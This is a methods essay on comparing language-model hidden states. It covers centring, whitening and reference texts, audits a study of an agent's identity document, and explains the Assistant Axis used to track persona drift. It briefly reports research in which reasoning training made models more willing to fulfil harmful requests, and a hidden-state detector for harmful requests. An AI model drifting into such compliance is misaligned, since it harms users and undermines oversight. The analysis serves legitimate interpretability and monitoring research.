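Cosine similarity divides by the norms, so computing it on centred vectors rescales each one to unit length, which can reverse a genuine difference. Liu and Shu re-analysed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people wrote short stories, some after seeing story ideas from an AI. Writers who saw an AI idea wrote more similar stories. On raw vectors, Liu and Shu found the same under all three of their encoders, with effects of 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centring on the mean of all the stories, the effect reversed, to −0.39 under BGE, −0.30 under DeBERTa and −0.23 under mpnet.

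The AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall mean, and two thirds of that mean came from the AI conditions. A simplified version with two groups shows why this matters. Let the AI-assisted stories make up two thirds of the sample, with a group mean at $g$ after centring. The human-only mean must then be at $-2g$, twice as far out. If the stories are scattered around their group means with typical distances $s_A$ and $s_H$, the average centred cosines are

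$$\text{AI-assisted: }\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+s_A^2}\qquad\qquad\text{human-only: }\frac{4\|g\|^2}{4\|g\|^2+s_H^2}$$

The AI-assisted stories are more alike whenever $s_A$ is smaller than $s_H$. Yet their centred cosine is lower whenever $s_A$ is larger than half of $s_H$. For any value in between, the centred cosine gives the wrong answer. Take $\|g\|=1$, $s_A=4$, $s_H=5$ and an overall mean of norm 20 at right angles to $g$:

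| Measure | AI-assisted | Human-only | Group that looks more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.96 | 0.94 | AI-assisted |
| Centred cosine | 0.06 | 0.14 | Human-only |
| Squared distance to group mean | 16 | 25 | AI-assisted |

If most of the reference texts in a persona study are ordinary assistant replies, the assistant is the group closest to the mean, and centred cosine may make it look less consistent than a pirate persona that actually varies more.

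Liu and Shu recommend measuring how far each text is from the centre of its own group, leaving that text out when computing the centre:

$$D_i=\Big\|x_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\Big\|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts in the group. Subtracting a constant from every vector leaves $D_i$ unchanged, and the result is not rescaled. This measure recovered the effect under all three encoders, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. Liu and Shu scaled the original vectors to unit length before computing $D_i$. Scaling hidden states to unit length once, before any centring, keeps differences in norm out of the comparison.

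Like any Euclidean distance between pooled vectors, $D_i$ still shrinks as texts get longer. The AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17% longer, and with length controlled the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06). Comparisons of $D_i$ should therefore also be made within length bands.

### When a constant cancels by itself

A persona direction is a difference between two means, so any constant $c$ in all the hidden states cancels without centring:

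$$(m_1+c)-(m_2+c)=m_1-m_2$$

Zeng and colleagues point this out for their steering vectors, the directions they add to a model's activations to change its output. In UniAR's middle layers, the difference between happy and sad sentences had a cosine of 0.47 with the difference between happy and sad images, with or without centring. But the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image, so two directions can be similar even when the groups they come from are far apart.

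A constant offset also shifts every projection onto a persona direction by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. It can still distort the cosine between a raw hidden state and a persona direction, because it changes the hidden state's norm and can add to its dot product with the direction.

Only what the two sets of replies have in common cancels, so differences in length, vocabulary and format remain in the direction.

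Comparing several directions built from the same baseline causes a further problem. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $b$ be the departures of two personas and a neutral baseline from the overall mean, all of norm 1 and at right angles to one another. Then

$$\cos(p_1-b,\;p_2-b)=\frac{\|b\|^2}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2}=0.5$$

Subtracting the default assistant's hidden state from each persona's should produce directions with positive cosines between them, even when the personas have nothing in common, because the directions all point away from the same baseline. Centring on the mean of many personas avoids this.

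### Standardising and removing leading directions

Standardising subtracts the mean of each dimension and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardising stops a few dimensions from dominating the similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardising, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the apparent drop in quality in later layers disappeared.

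Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that standardising treats each dimension separately, so correlations between dimensions remain. Suppose two dimensions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Standardising leaves both unchanged, so the variance is still 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. A confound spread over many correlated dimensions, each with modest variance, can therefore still dominate the cosine. Standardising also depends on the coordinate system, since rotating the space first would give different standardised vectors.

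A different approach is to find the directions along which the reference vectors vary most, called principal components, and remove the first $K$ of them:

$$x''=x'-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_k\cdot x')\,u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the $k$-th component, with norm 1. Choosing $K$ is largely guesswork, and Liu and Shu found that removing components worked less well than handling length directly. The leading direction of their raw DeBERTa vectors accounted for 99.9% of average similarity. After they projected it out, the estimated effect was 15.1 standard deviations with a baseline starting in 2019 and −2.3 with one starting in 2021. Centring had a similar problem, because it moved the length signal into the new leading directions.

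The larger danger for persona research is that the leading component may represent the persona itself. Lu and colleagues found that the first principal component of their role vectors had a cosine above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of all three models. Removing it would delete at least half of the axis's squared length ($0.71^2\approx0.5$). The default assistant was almost at the edge of the roles' range on this component but much nearer the middle on the next nine, so without the first component it would look like a typical role.

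Components fitted to general text are less likely to coincide with persona, but the overlap may still be large. Lu and colleagues' persona components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary assistant replies.

### Whitening and the data it needs

Whitening rescales the space along its principal components until every direction has variance 1 and none are correlated. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the reference vectors, $U$ the matrix of its principal components and $\Lambda$ the diagonal matrix of their variances. Then

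$$z=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^{\top}(x-\mu_{\text{ref}})$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, called a ridge, prevents division by a variance near zero. For two directions $a$ and $b$ that are already differences of means, no centring is necessary, and the whitened cosine is

$$\cos_w(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}b}{\sqrt{(a^{\top}\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}a)(b^{\top}\Sigma_\varepsilon^{-1}b)}},\qquad \Sigma_\varepsilon=\Sigma+\varepsilon I$$

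Holstege and colleagues show that whitening can help by removing a bias in ordinary linear probes. These probes are biased towards high-variance directions because small weights are enough to separate the classes along them. In bird photographs whose background usually matched the species, whitening raised accuracy on the hardest group by 13.5 percentage points over no correction and by 23.6 over standardising, so standardising was about 10 points worse than no correction. In a text task where negation words were the misleading cue, whitening made no significant difference. They note that the method relies on high-variance features being spurious, which Lu and colleagues' results make doubtful for personas.

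Whitening also needs many reference texts. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space, so there is nothing to correct. With $n$ independent texts, the estimated variances still range from about $(1-\sqrt{4096/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{4096/n})^2$:

| Reference texts | Smallest estimated variance | Largest estimated variance | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 3.63 | about 400 |
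| 10,000 | 0.13 | 2.69 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 2.3 |

With 5,000 texts and no regularisation, whitening would stretch one direction 20 times as much as another from sampling error alone. With fewer texts than dimensions, some directions have an estimated variance of zero. Using a million tokens from a few hundred replies does not solve this, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

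Shrinkage, the usual remedy, moves the estimated variances towards their average. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested it in a detector that uses hidden states to identify harmful requests. On Llama 8B, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.3 with an unregularised covariance and 86.3 with shrinkage. It was already 85.2 when the detector used each dimension's variance but ignored correlations, which amounts to standardising. The paper recommends shrinkage especially when data are scarce, but with 100 examples a fixed ridge scored 81.7 and shrinkage scored 79.6.

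Reducing the number of dimensions first is another option. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) whitened Llama 2 7B vectors to choose training examples, and got the best results when it kept 768 of the 4,096 dimensions.

Even with good estimates, whitening does not help every model. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) classified texts from a few labelled examples and compared a regularised whitening method with choosing the nearest class mean. Whitening did better in all 16 settings on E5-Mistral, by 7.1 points on average, but worse in all 16 on BGE-large. The difference in the models' number of dimensions did not explain this.

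Whitening can also increase the effect of length. Suppose content occupies 100 of 4,096 dimensions and the rest contain only token noise. Whitening gives all dimensions equal variance at the reference texts' typical length, so two texts of that length with identical content have a cosine similarity of about 100/4,096, or 0.02. For texts ten times as long, the noise variance is a tenth as large and the similarity rises to about 0.20.

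### Two studies that relied on whitening

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) tested how much whitening changes the results of published types of bias test. One test, for example, measures whether flower names are closer to pleasant words than insect names are. They ran ten such tests on seven models, none of them a current chat model. They estimated the covariance from up to 100,000 reference samples, with a ridge of 0.001. In GPT-2, whitening reduced the average cosine similarity of random pairs from 0.997 to 0.001.

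After whitening, 48 of the 70 results kept their significance status, 12 stopped being significant and 10 became significant. Some also changed sign. Before whitening, musical instruments were less associated with pleasant words than weapons were in GPT-2 (an effect size of −0.87), but after whitening they were more associated (1.05). The whitened result is easier to believe because people reliably show the same association. Whitening also raised the correlation between GPT-2's word similarities and human ratings from 0.26 to 0.62.

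Other changes are harder to judge. Eight of the 12 results that disappeared were about race, where the right answer is less obvious. Whitening also lowered agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity, from 0.63 to 0.58 in BERT and from 0.84 to 0.79 in a BERT version trained to compare sentences. Anisotropy was a poor predictor of which models' results would change. RoBERTa was highly anisotropic, with a random-pair cosine of 0.95, but only one of its ten results changed status. Ono and colleagues advise reporting the raw and whitened results together, and persona studies should do the same.

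Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used whitened cosines to investigate why training on harmless reasoning problems made two Qwen2.5 models more likely to fulfil harmful requests. At each layer they computed a safety direction, the mean hidden state for refusals minus that for compliant replies, and a reasoning direction, the mean for correct solutions minus that for incorrect ones. The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 in the 7B model, with minima of −0.23 and −0.75. They conclude that improving reasoning pushes the model's hidden states away from safety.

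Their covariance came from only 600 hidden states, in spaces of 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions. After centring, 600 vectors can vary in at most 599 directions, so the estimated variance was zero in at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger. Each of those directions gets a weight of 1,000, set only by the ridge of 0.001, while a direction with a variance of 1 gets a weight of about 1. The 600 states came from the ends of prompts, but both persona-like directions came from the ends of full replies. Much of each persona-like direction may therefore lie in the directions where the sample had no variance, and those parts would dominate the cosine.

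Whitening could not remove the differences in text either. The correct solutions were reference answers and the incorrect ones were the model's own, so the reasoning direction also separates two kinds of author. The negative sign over many consecutive layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues also found that penalising movement along the safety direction during training cut harmful replies in the 7B model from 25% to 11%. This is evidence, independent of the whitened cosine, that the safety direction matters, but it doesn't show that the two directions oppose each other. Recomputing the cosines with tens of thousands of reply endings and several ridge values would check this directly.

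### Which texts set the mean and the covariance

A centred cosine compares how two personas differ from the mean of the reference texts, so changing those texts can change how personas rank by similarity. Suppose hidden states have one dimension for how lively a text is, one for how technical it is, and a third that is always 20. The assistant is at (4, 4, 20), a tax adviser at (4, 8, 20) and a tour guide at (8, 4, 20). The adviser and the guide are equally far from the assistant, and each has a raw cosine of 0.98 with it.

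If the reference is casual chat, with a mean of (4, 0, 20), the assistant and the adviser both differ from it only in being more technical, so their centred cosine is 1. If the reference is encyclopaedia articles, with a mean of (0, 4, 20), it is instead the assistant and the guide whose centred cosine is 1, because both differ from the reference only in being livelier.

The covariance has its own effect. Let liveliness have a variance of 16 in casual chat and technicality a variance of 1, with the values swapped in the encyclopaedia. Whitening divides each dimension by its standard deviation, 4 or 1:

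| Reference texts | Centred cosine with assistant: adviser | Centred cosine with assistant: guide | Whitened distance from assistant: adviser | Whitened distance from assistant: guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1 | 0.71 | 4 | 1 |
| Encyclopaedia | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Changing the reference reverses both rankings. Even with the same reference, the centred cosine and the whitened distance rank different personas as closer to the assistant.

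Published studies have chosen quite different references. Ono and colleagues used Wikipedia text, and they list as limitations that they did not test the effect of this choice or of the ridge. Half of Zhu and colleagues' reference prompts were harmful requests, so harmfulness was probably one of the largest sources of variance and therefore one of those that whitening shrank most. Zeng and colleagues used the midpoint of two group means so that the larger group would not shift the reference towards itself.

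A sensible reference for comparing personas is a large set of replies to the same questions from many other personas, weighting each persona equally. For measuring drift, a sensible reference is the default assistant's replies to varied requests. The reference texts should use the same template and pooling rule as the texts under study and cover the same range of lengths, and the researcher should choose them before seeing the persona scores. Repeating the analysis with a second plausible reference shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of reference.

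### Corrections and confounds

The entries below assume enough reference texts of a suitable kind.

| Correction | Shared direction | Dominant dimensions | Text length | Vocabulary and format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring, then cosine | Removed | Reduced: large constants go, large variances stay | Often made worse | Untouched |
| Standardising | Removed | Removed | Can be made worse | Mostly untouched |
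| Removing leading components | Removed | Reduced | Reduced or made worse | Reduced only if among the leading components |
| Whitening | Removed | Removed | Can be made worse | Reduced where the reference texts vary most, made worse where they vary least |
| Difference of means | Removed | Reduced: constants cancel | Untouched if the two sets differ in length | Untouched if the two sets differ |
| Squared distance to group mean | Removed | Reduced: constants cancel | Untouched | Untouched |

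## A worked audit: an agent's identity document

Vasilenko's *Identity as Attractor* (April 2026) is a good study to check this way because it includes enough numbers for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. It concerns YAR, an AI agent that Vasilenko built to keep the same memory and character across sessions. On a project page written before the experiment, Vasilenko (2026) describes the agent's identity document as "coordinates in the model's activation space" rather than instructions.

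If that is right, every rewording of the document should lead to the same region. The paper calls such a region an attractor, the usual term for a state that a system moves towards from many starting points.

### The design and the main result

The original document has 609 words (1,631 tokens) and is in Russian, apart from some JSON commands. It sets out the agent's drives, a reasoning routine, a six-level memory and a profile of the user. Vasilenko rewrote it by hand seven times, changing the sentences, section names and layout but keeping the content. Seven control documents in a similar format describe other agents: a financial analyst, a medical companion, a creative companion, a legal adviser, a fitness coach, a language tutor and a business strategist.

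Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once, averaged the hidden states over all tokens at layers 8, 16 and 24, and computed cosine distances between the averages. The eight YAR documents form 28 pairs with each other and 56 pairs with the seven controls. Vasilenko then ran the same documents through Gemma 2 9B.

| Model and layer | Within YAR | YAR to controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
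| Llama, 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.41 |
| Llama, 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.37 |
| Llama, 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.32 |
| Gemma, 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 0.33 |
| Gemma, 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 0.39 |
| Gemma, 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 0.36 |

At layers 8 and 24 of Llama, the largest distance within YAR is smaller than the smallest distance between YAR and a control, so YAR separates cleanly from the controls. All the distances are small in absolute terms, since a distance of 0.026 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.974.

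The within-YAR distance and the distances to the controls are both lower at layer 24. Vasilenko also takes the drop within YAR as a sign that the versions converge as they pass through the model. But the ratio of within-YAR distance to control distance falls steadily in Llama and not in Gemma, so the evidence for convergence comes from one model.

### How much of the gap is structure?

The study is better controlled than most. Vasilenko committed the plan to a public code repository before collecting data, and reports that every paraphrase and control was within 15% of the original's token count. At around 1,500 tokens, the length formula predicts that a difference of that size would have little effect.

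To test the effect of the JSON commands, Vasilenko replaced those in the control documents with YAR's. This brought the controls closer to YAR by only 0.0009 in Llama and 0.0004 in Gemma. A stricter test used three new documents that described an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach but had YAR's eleven section headers, its JSON keys and nearly its exact length. These documents were still much further from YAR than its paraphrases were.

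For Llama, the paper puts the contribution of structure at about 15%. That figure fits 0.004 divided by 0.026, the whole distance between YAR and the controls. But the result that needs explaining is the gap between 0.0260 and 0.0106, so the relevant share is

$$\frac{D_{\text{controls}}-D_{\text{same structure}}}{D_{\text{controls}}-D_{\text{within}}}$$

| Model and layer | Ordinary controls | Same-structure controls | Share of the gap closed |
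|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 | 0.0260 | 0.0223 | 24% |
| Llama, 16 | 0.0329 | 0.0258 | 34% |
| Llama, 24 | 0.0221 | 0.0182 | 26% |
| Gemma, 8 | 0.0107 | 0.0088 | 26% |
| Gemma, 16 | 0.0082 | 0.0074 | 16% |
| Gemma, 24 | 0.0075 | 0.0074 | 2% |

These shares are rough, because the three new agents also have different jobs from most of the original seven. Still, Vasilenko's summary page is wrong to call the structural confound "ruled out". The paper uses the same phrase for layers 16 and 24 of Gemma, where the two kinds of control did not differ significantly, but a non-significant result from three documents can't exclude an effect of 16%. Most of the gap remains, though, so the wording or content of the documents matters as well as their layout.

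### An effect size with a ceiling

The paper reports an effect size, Cohen's d, of 1.91 for Llama's layer 8. As *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains, the usual d for two groups divides the difference between their means by the pooled standard deviation, which measures spread around each group's own mean. For layer 8 this gives

$$s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{27\,(0.0032)^2+55\,(0.0036)^2}{82}}\approx0.0035,\qquad d=\frac{0.0260-0.0106}{0.0035}\approx4.4$$

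Dividing instead by the standard deviation of all 84 distances, about 0.0081, gives the published figure. The same substitution reproduces the values for layers 16 and 24 to within rounding. Because this standard deviation includes the gap between the groups, it grows with the effect it is supposed to scale. With groups of 28 and 56, d calculated this way can't exceed about 2.1, even if the distances within each group are all identical.

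The main result is therefore stronger on the usual scale than Vasilenko reports. But the error undermines the paper's conclusion that truncating the documents amplifies the effect and that the identity signal is concentrated near the beginning. That conclusion rests on d values at layer 8 of 3.09 for the first 512 tokens and 2.37 for the first 256. Both values exceed the ceiling, so they must come from a different formula and can't be compared with 1.91. The gap itself shrinks with truncation, from 0.0154 for full documents to 0.0107 at 512 tokens and 0.0047 at 256.

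Even the corrected figure of 4.4 is hard to compare with the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. That threshold assumes independent observations, such as people in two treatment groups, but the observations here are distances between a handful of documents, so they aren't independent.

### Eighty-four distances from fifteen documents

The paper's headline p-value, below $10^{-27}$, comes from a t-test that treats the 84 distances as independent. The distances are not independent, because each YAR document is used in 14 of them and each control in eight. If one document is unusual, all its distances shift together.

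The original is at the edge of the YAR cluster, and its paraphrases resemble each other more than they resemble it. At layer 8, the 28 distances within the cluster average 0.0106, but the 21 between paraphrases average only 0.0089, so the seven between the original and its paraphrases must average about 0.016. Length may contribute, since every paraphrase is shorter than the original, at 1,389 to 1,500 tokens. The habits of the one person who wrote all seven paraphrases may also contribute.

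Researchers call the mistake of counting dependent measurements as separate cases pseudo-replication. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* warns that it inflates the sample size and produces false positives. Shuffling the labels of whole documents avoids this. There are

$$\binom{15}{8}=6{,}435$$

ways to choose which eight of the fifteen documents count as YAR. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that the real arrangement is always one of the possibilities. If a researcher works through all of them, the smallest attainable p-value is 1/6,435, or about 0.00016.

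Vasilenko reports a permutation test with p below 0.0001 because none of 10,000 shuffles exceeded the observed gap. But fifteen documents can't be grouped in enough different ways to give a p-value that small. The test with three same-structure controls has only 165 possible arrangements, so its p-value can't be lower than about 0.006, yet the paper again reports p below 0.0001. If the real arrangement is the most extreme, as the clean separation suggests, both corrected p-values are still below the paper's significance threshold of 0.0167.

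The larger problem is that the test rejects a null hypothesis that was implausible from the start. The null hypothesis is that the eight YAR documents and the seven controls are interchangeable, but seven of the eight are rewrites of the other one, so nobody would expect them to vary as much as documents about seven different agents. A general claim about identity documents needs a sample of different agents, and the main experiment has paraphrases for only one.

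### Paraphrases of anything may cluster

Vasilenko saw this objection and wrote seven paraphrases of a control agent, a financial analyst called Sigma. These paraphrases also clustered. At Llama's layer 8, the average distance was 0.0120 between versions and 0.0324 between agents. Vasilenko accepts that clustering is a general property of how language models represent paraphrases.

The remaining result specific to YAR is that its versions are somewhat closer together than Sigma's at all three layers of both models. The p-values range from 0.001 to 0.091, but they are again calculated as if the distances were independent. Sigma's document is also shorter, at 146 words, about a quarter of the length of YAR's. Vasilenko suggests that a longer and more elaborate document gives the model a more specific identity.

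Averaging alone could produce the same difference. When two texts are a quarter as long, token noise adds about four times as much to the distance between them. That increase would explain the whole difference from Sigma if noise made up just 4% of the distance between YAR's versions at Llama's layer 8. The share needed is 6% to 8% in most other cases and 17% at Gemma's layer 24. Cutting the documents to the same length would show whether noise explains the difference.

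Sigma's length also seems inconsistent with the length matching in the main experiment. The paper labels Sigma the first of the seven controls, all of which should have at least 1,386 tokens. At YAR's rate of 2.7 tokens per word, Sigma's 146 words would come to about 390 tokens. Perhaps the paraphrase test used a shorter description of the same agent, or the word count is wrong. If the controls were that short, the main comparison would be confounded by length.

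### Identity or topic

The control agents differ from YAR in much more than identity. They do different jobs for different users, and their documents are about money, exercise or law, while YAR's is about memory and self-reflection. Even the same-structure controls change the agent's name, user, field and reasoning style together. Any of these differences could move the average hidden state.

The study's main comparison leaves out the distances among the control agents, which would help to show how unusual YAR is. They can be recovered from the published centroids, the average vectors of each group. If all document vectors are scaled to norm 1, a group of $n$ documents with average pairwise distance $\bar D$ has a centroid $c$ that satisfies

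$$\|c\|^2=1-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar D,\qquad 1-D_{\text{between}}=\|c_{\text{YAR}}\|\,\|c_{\text{controls}}\|\cos(c_{\text{YAR}},c_{\text{controls}})$$

At layer 24, the distance between the two centroids was 0.0105 in Llama and 0.0044 in Gemma. Solving for $\bar D$ among the controls gives about 0.020 in Llama and 0.0045 in Gemma. (This assumes that the pooled vectors had similar norms before scaling, which is reasonable for documents of similar length.)

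In Llama, two control agents are nearly as far from each other as they are from YAR, at 0.022, so YAR's document doesn't stand out. In Gemma, the controls are much closer to each other than to YAR, so over half of the gap at that layer comes from something that distinguishes YAR from all of them. It can't be the headers or commands, because sharing those made almost no difference there. Subject matter is a plausible explanation, since the controls mostly have ordinary professions and YAR does not.

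### What the last token shows

Mean pooling over the document measures how the model represents the text it is reading. A claim that the model has taken on an identity would need a difference at the last token, where the model is about to respond. Vasilenko tried last-token pooling and found no significant difference for full or truncated documents. For full documents at layer 8, the average distance was 0.234 within YAR and 0.238 between YAR and the controls.

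Vasilenko's explanation is that the last token mostly encodes what comes next, while identity is spread over the whole document. This explanation can't hold for all document content. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content, and the last token worked best on the environmental task.

The null result may instead come from how the documents end. Cutting a document at 512 tokens leaves it ending on an arbitrary word, and the within-YAR distance then rises from 0.234 to 0.761. A fairer test would add the same question to the end of every document and read the hidden state at the final token. Until someone runs that test, the last-token result is evidence, though not decisive evidence, against the claim that the model has entered an identity.

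### Very short texts look very far away

A neutral prompt was 0.839 from YAR's centroid at Llama's layer 8, more than thirty times as far as the control agents were. Vasilenko uses the neutral prompt as a starting point and measures how far other texts move the model towards YAR. At layer 24, a draft of the paper about YAR moves the model 65% of the way from the neutral prompt to the original document. Vasilenko interprets this as a difference between knowing about an identity and operating as one.

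The neutral prompt may be far away mainly because it is short, so the first token's very large vector dominates the prompt's average. This explanation is plausible but untested. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the first token's norm was roughly 14 times that of later tokens.

Vasilenko's data include a better starting point, an unrelated paper about protein folding. Measured from there, the draft about YAR covers only 23% of the distance in Llama, and in Gemma the figure falls from 74% to 39%. Some of what remains may reflect shared vocabulary. The unrelated paper was also three times as long as the draft. Vasilenko argues that this makes the test conservative, because the extra length dilutes the average and keeps the unrelated paper further from YAR. But if length has that effect here, it favours the draft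 and makes the test less conservative.

Shortness may also explain an odd result in another test. Vasilenko condensed YAR's document to 88 words and compared this distillation with thirty random excerpts of similar word count. At layer 8, the distillation was 0.248 from the centroid, while the excerpts averaged 0.583 with a standard deviation of 0.034. But an earlier random excerpt had scored 0.198, closer than the distillation. That score is eleven standard deviations below the later average, so chance is a poor explanation, though Vasilenko dismisses the excerpt as unrepresentative.

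The earlier two-direction example, in which the first token adds a fixed vector to every average, suggests a possible explanation. Suppose the distillation has about 236 tokens, as 88 words of the original would, and we set the first token's weight at each layer to match the distillation's score. The thirty excerpts then score like texts of roughly 70 to 80 tokens at all three layers, and the earlier excerpt scores like a text of about 280. So the thirty excerpts may have had far fewer tokens than the distillation despite the matched word counts. This estimate ignores all differences in content, but counting the tokens would quickly confirm or refute the explanation.

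### Two extra answers about memory

The study's only behavioural evidence comes from steering. Vasilenko subtracted the controls' centroid from YAR's at layer 24, scaled the result to norm 1, and added it to Llama's hidden states at four strengths while the model answered five questions. Each answer received one point for each of five features it showed: continuity of memory, JSON commands, references to drives or priorities, reflection on its own thinking, and proactivity.

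| Condition | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No document, no steering | 1.40 |
| Steering at strength 5 | 1.80 |
| Steering at strength 10 | 1.40 |
| Steering at strength 15 | 0.80 |
| Steering at strength 20 | 0.40 |
| Full YAR document in the system prompt | 2.00 |

The rise in the average score from 1.40 to 1.80 is a total of two points over five questions. The number of answers showing continuity of memory rose from three to five, which accounts for the entire gain. YAR's document covers memory at length and one of the questions is about what the model remembers, so steering with a direction for the topic of memory could have the same effect. Steering with a random direction, or with one taken from a text about memory that describes no agent, would have provided a comparison.

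The scoring is also insensitive, since the full document earned only ten of 25 possible points, three more than no document. Results for Gemma were unusable because its chat template has no system role. Vasilenko calls the test exploratory and "directional rather than conclusive".

### What stands, and a rerun to decide the rest

The geometric result holds in two models, where reworded versions of one identity document have more similar average hidden states than documents about other agents, even when the other documents share its headers and commands. Vasilenko limits the main claim to this result and says the data do not prove that hidden states are pulled towards a fixed point. He also concedes that the samples are small, that some structural effect remains in Llama, and that keyword scoring is a crude measure of behaviour. Testing the broader claim that an identity document positions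 the model as a particular agent requires a different experiment.

That experiment should use many agents, in pairs with the same job but different characters, such as a cautious and a reckless financial adviser, or a strict and an indulgent fitness coach. Twelve jobs would be enough to start. Each agent needs an original identity document and four paraphrases by different writers, all cut to the same number of tokens. The experiment should also include pairs of similar product manuals, such as those for two similar washing machines, with paraphrases of each. These would show how tightly rewordings cluster when no identity is involved.

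After each document, the model should read the same question and the same short answer, and the audit should average hidden states only over the answer, as in Nadaf's experiment with reckless and cautious writers.

A word-count baseline for the documents themselves can show whether activations add anything. This comparison can follow *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which measured the vocabulary overlap between explanations by 15 language models, compared pairs from the same developer with pairs from different ones, and resampled whole exam questions so that related pairs stayed together. Here the unit to resample is the job, with both agents and all their paraphrases. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) recommends leaving out an item's distance to itself when the item is drawn twice, because including it would add false zeros.

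The rerun also needs to measure behaviour that a topic alone would not produce. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for deployed agents, includes such tasks. In one, the agent must recommend one of two plans to its collaborator without quoting the codes for its own preferences. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) asks an agent called Ada a fixed set of questions and compares the probabilities of its first output token, which requires no human scoring. Vasilenko plans a similar comparison of next-token probabilities as an extension.

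If the hidden states on the shared answer separate the cautious adviser from the reckless one, and paraphrases of either lead to the same choices, the document does more than set a topic. If the two advisers' states are no further apart than those of two paraphrases of one adviser, the original result was probably about subject matter. If the states separate the advisers no better than they separate the two washing-machine manuals, they are retaining information from earlier text, and nothing in the geometry is specific to identity.

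## Measuring distance from the assistant persona

Vasilenko's study averaged hidden states over a document that the model was reading. To check whether a deployed model is still in character, a developer has to score the replies it writes. The best-known method projects the replies' hidden states onto the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues built in January 2026 for the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

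### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, ranging from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive. They had another model write five system prompts for each role. Under each prompt, the model under study answered the same 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 1,200 replies per role.

A judge model labelled a reply "fully role-playing" if the model took on the role without mentioning that it was an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. Lu and colleagues discarded the rest. A role got a separate vector for each label with at least ten replies, so a role such as "robot" could have two vectors. Each vector is the mean hidden state over all the tokens of those replies, usually at the middle layer.

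The default assistant answered the same questions 1,200 times, under four neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt. The axis is the default mean minus the average of the $R$ fully role-playing vectors:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

Subtracting the other roles from the default assistant all but guarantees that the assistant lies towards one end of the resulting axis. Doing the same for the pirate would give a pirate axis with the pirate near its end. The principal components give better evidence that the assistant is special, because Lu and colleagues computed them from the role vectors alone and only then located the default assistant among them. It was almost at the edge of the first component, which runs from bards, ghosts and tricksters to reviewers, evaluators and analysts.

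The first component is also similar in all three models. A role's loading on it measures how closely the role's vector aligns with it, and these loadings correlate above 0.92 between any two models. For the second component, the correlation is 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but less than 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

A cosine above 0.71 still allows an angle of up to 45 degrees between the axis and the first component. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the default assistant was not at the end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for other models.

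Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explain 70% of the variance among role vectors. In ordinary assistant replies, the persona components explain 19% to 34% of the variance, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and syntax. The 19% to 34% may not all reflect persona either, since a change of subject can also move a reply along these components.

### What the subtraction leaves in

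Subtracting one mean from another removes any constant offset they share, but it doesn't remove the effects of differences in the replies' length, vocabulary and format. Asking every role the same questions keeps the questions' topics the same, but the replies can still differ in topic.

The judge's filter also adds a vocabulary difference, because fully role-playing replies cannot mention being an AI, while default replies can. Phrases such as "as a large language model" therefore count towards the assistant end. These disclaimers are arguably part of the assistant's character, but a model could keep writing them while its behaviour changed in other ways.

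The axis may also measure prose style. Bards and ghosts speak theatrically, while reviewers and analysts explain things, as the default assistant mostly does. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models far from the assistant end, they often wrote mystical, poetic prose. *Steering at the Source* traced persona steering in two smaller models to three attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in a single layer of each. These heads mainly changed style and had little effect on factual content.

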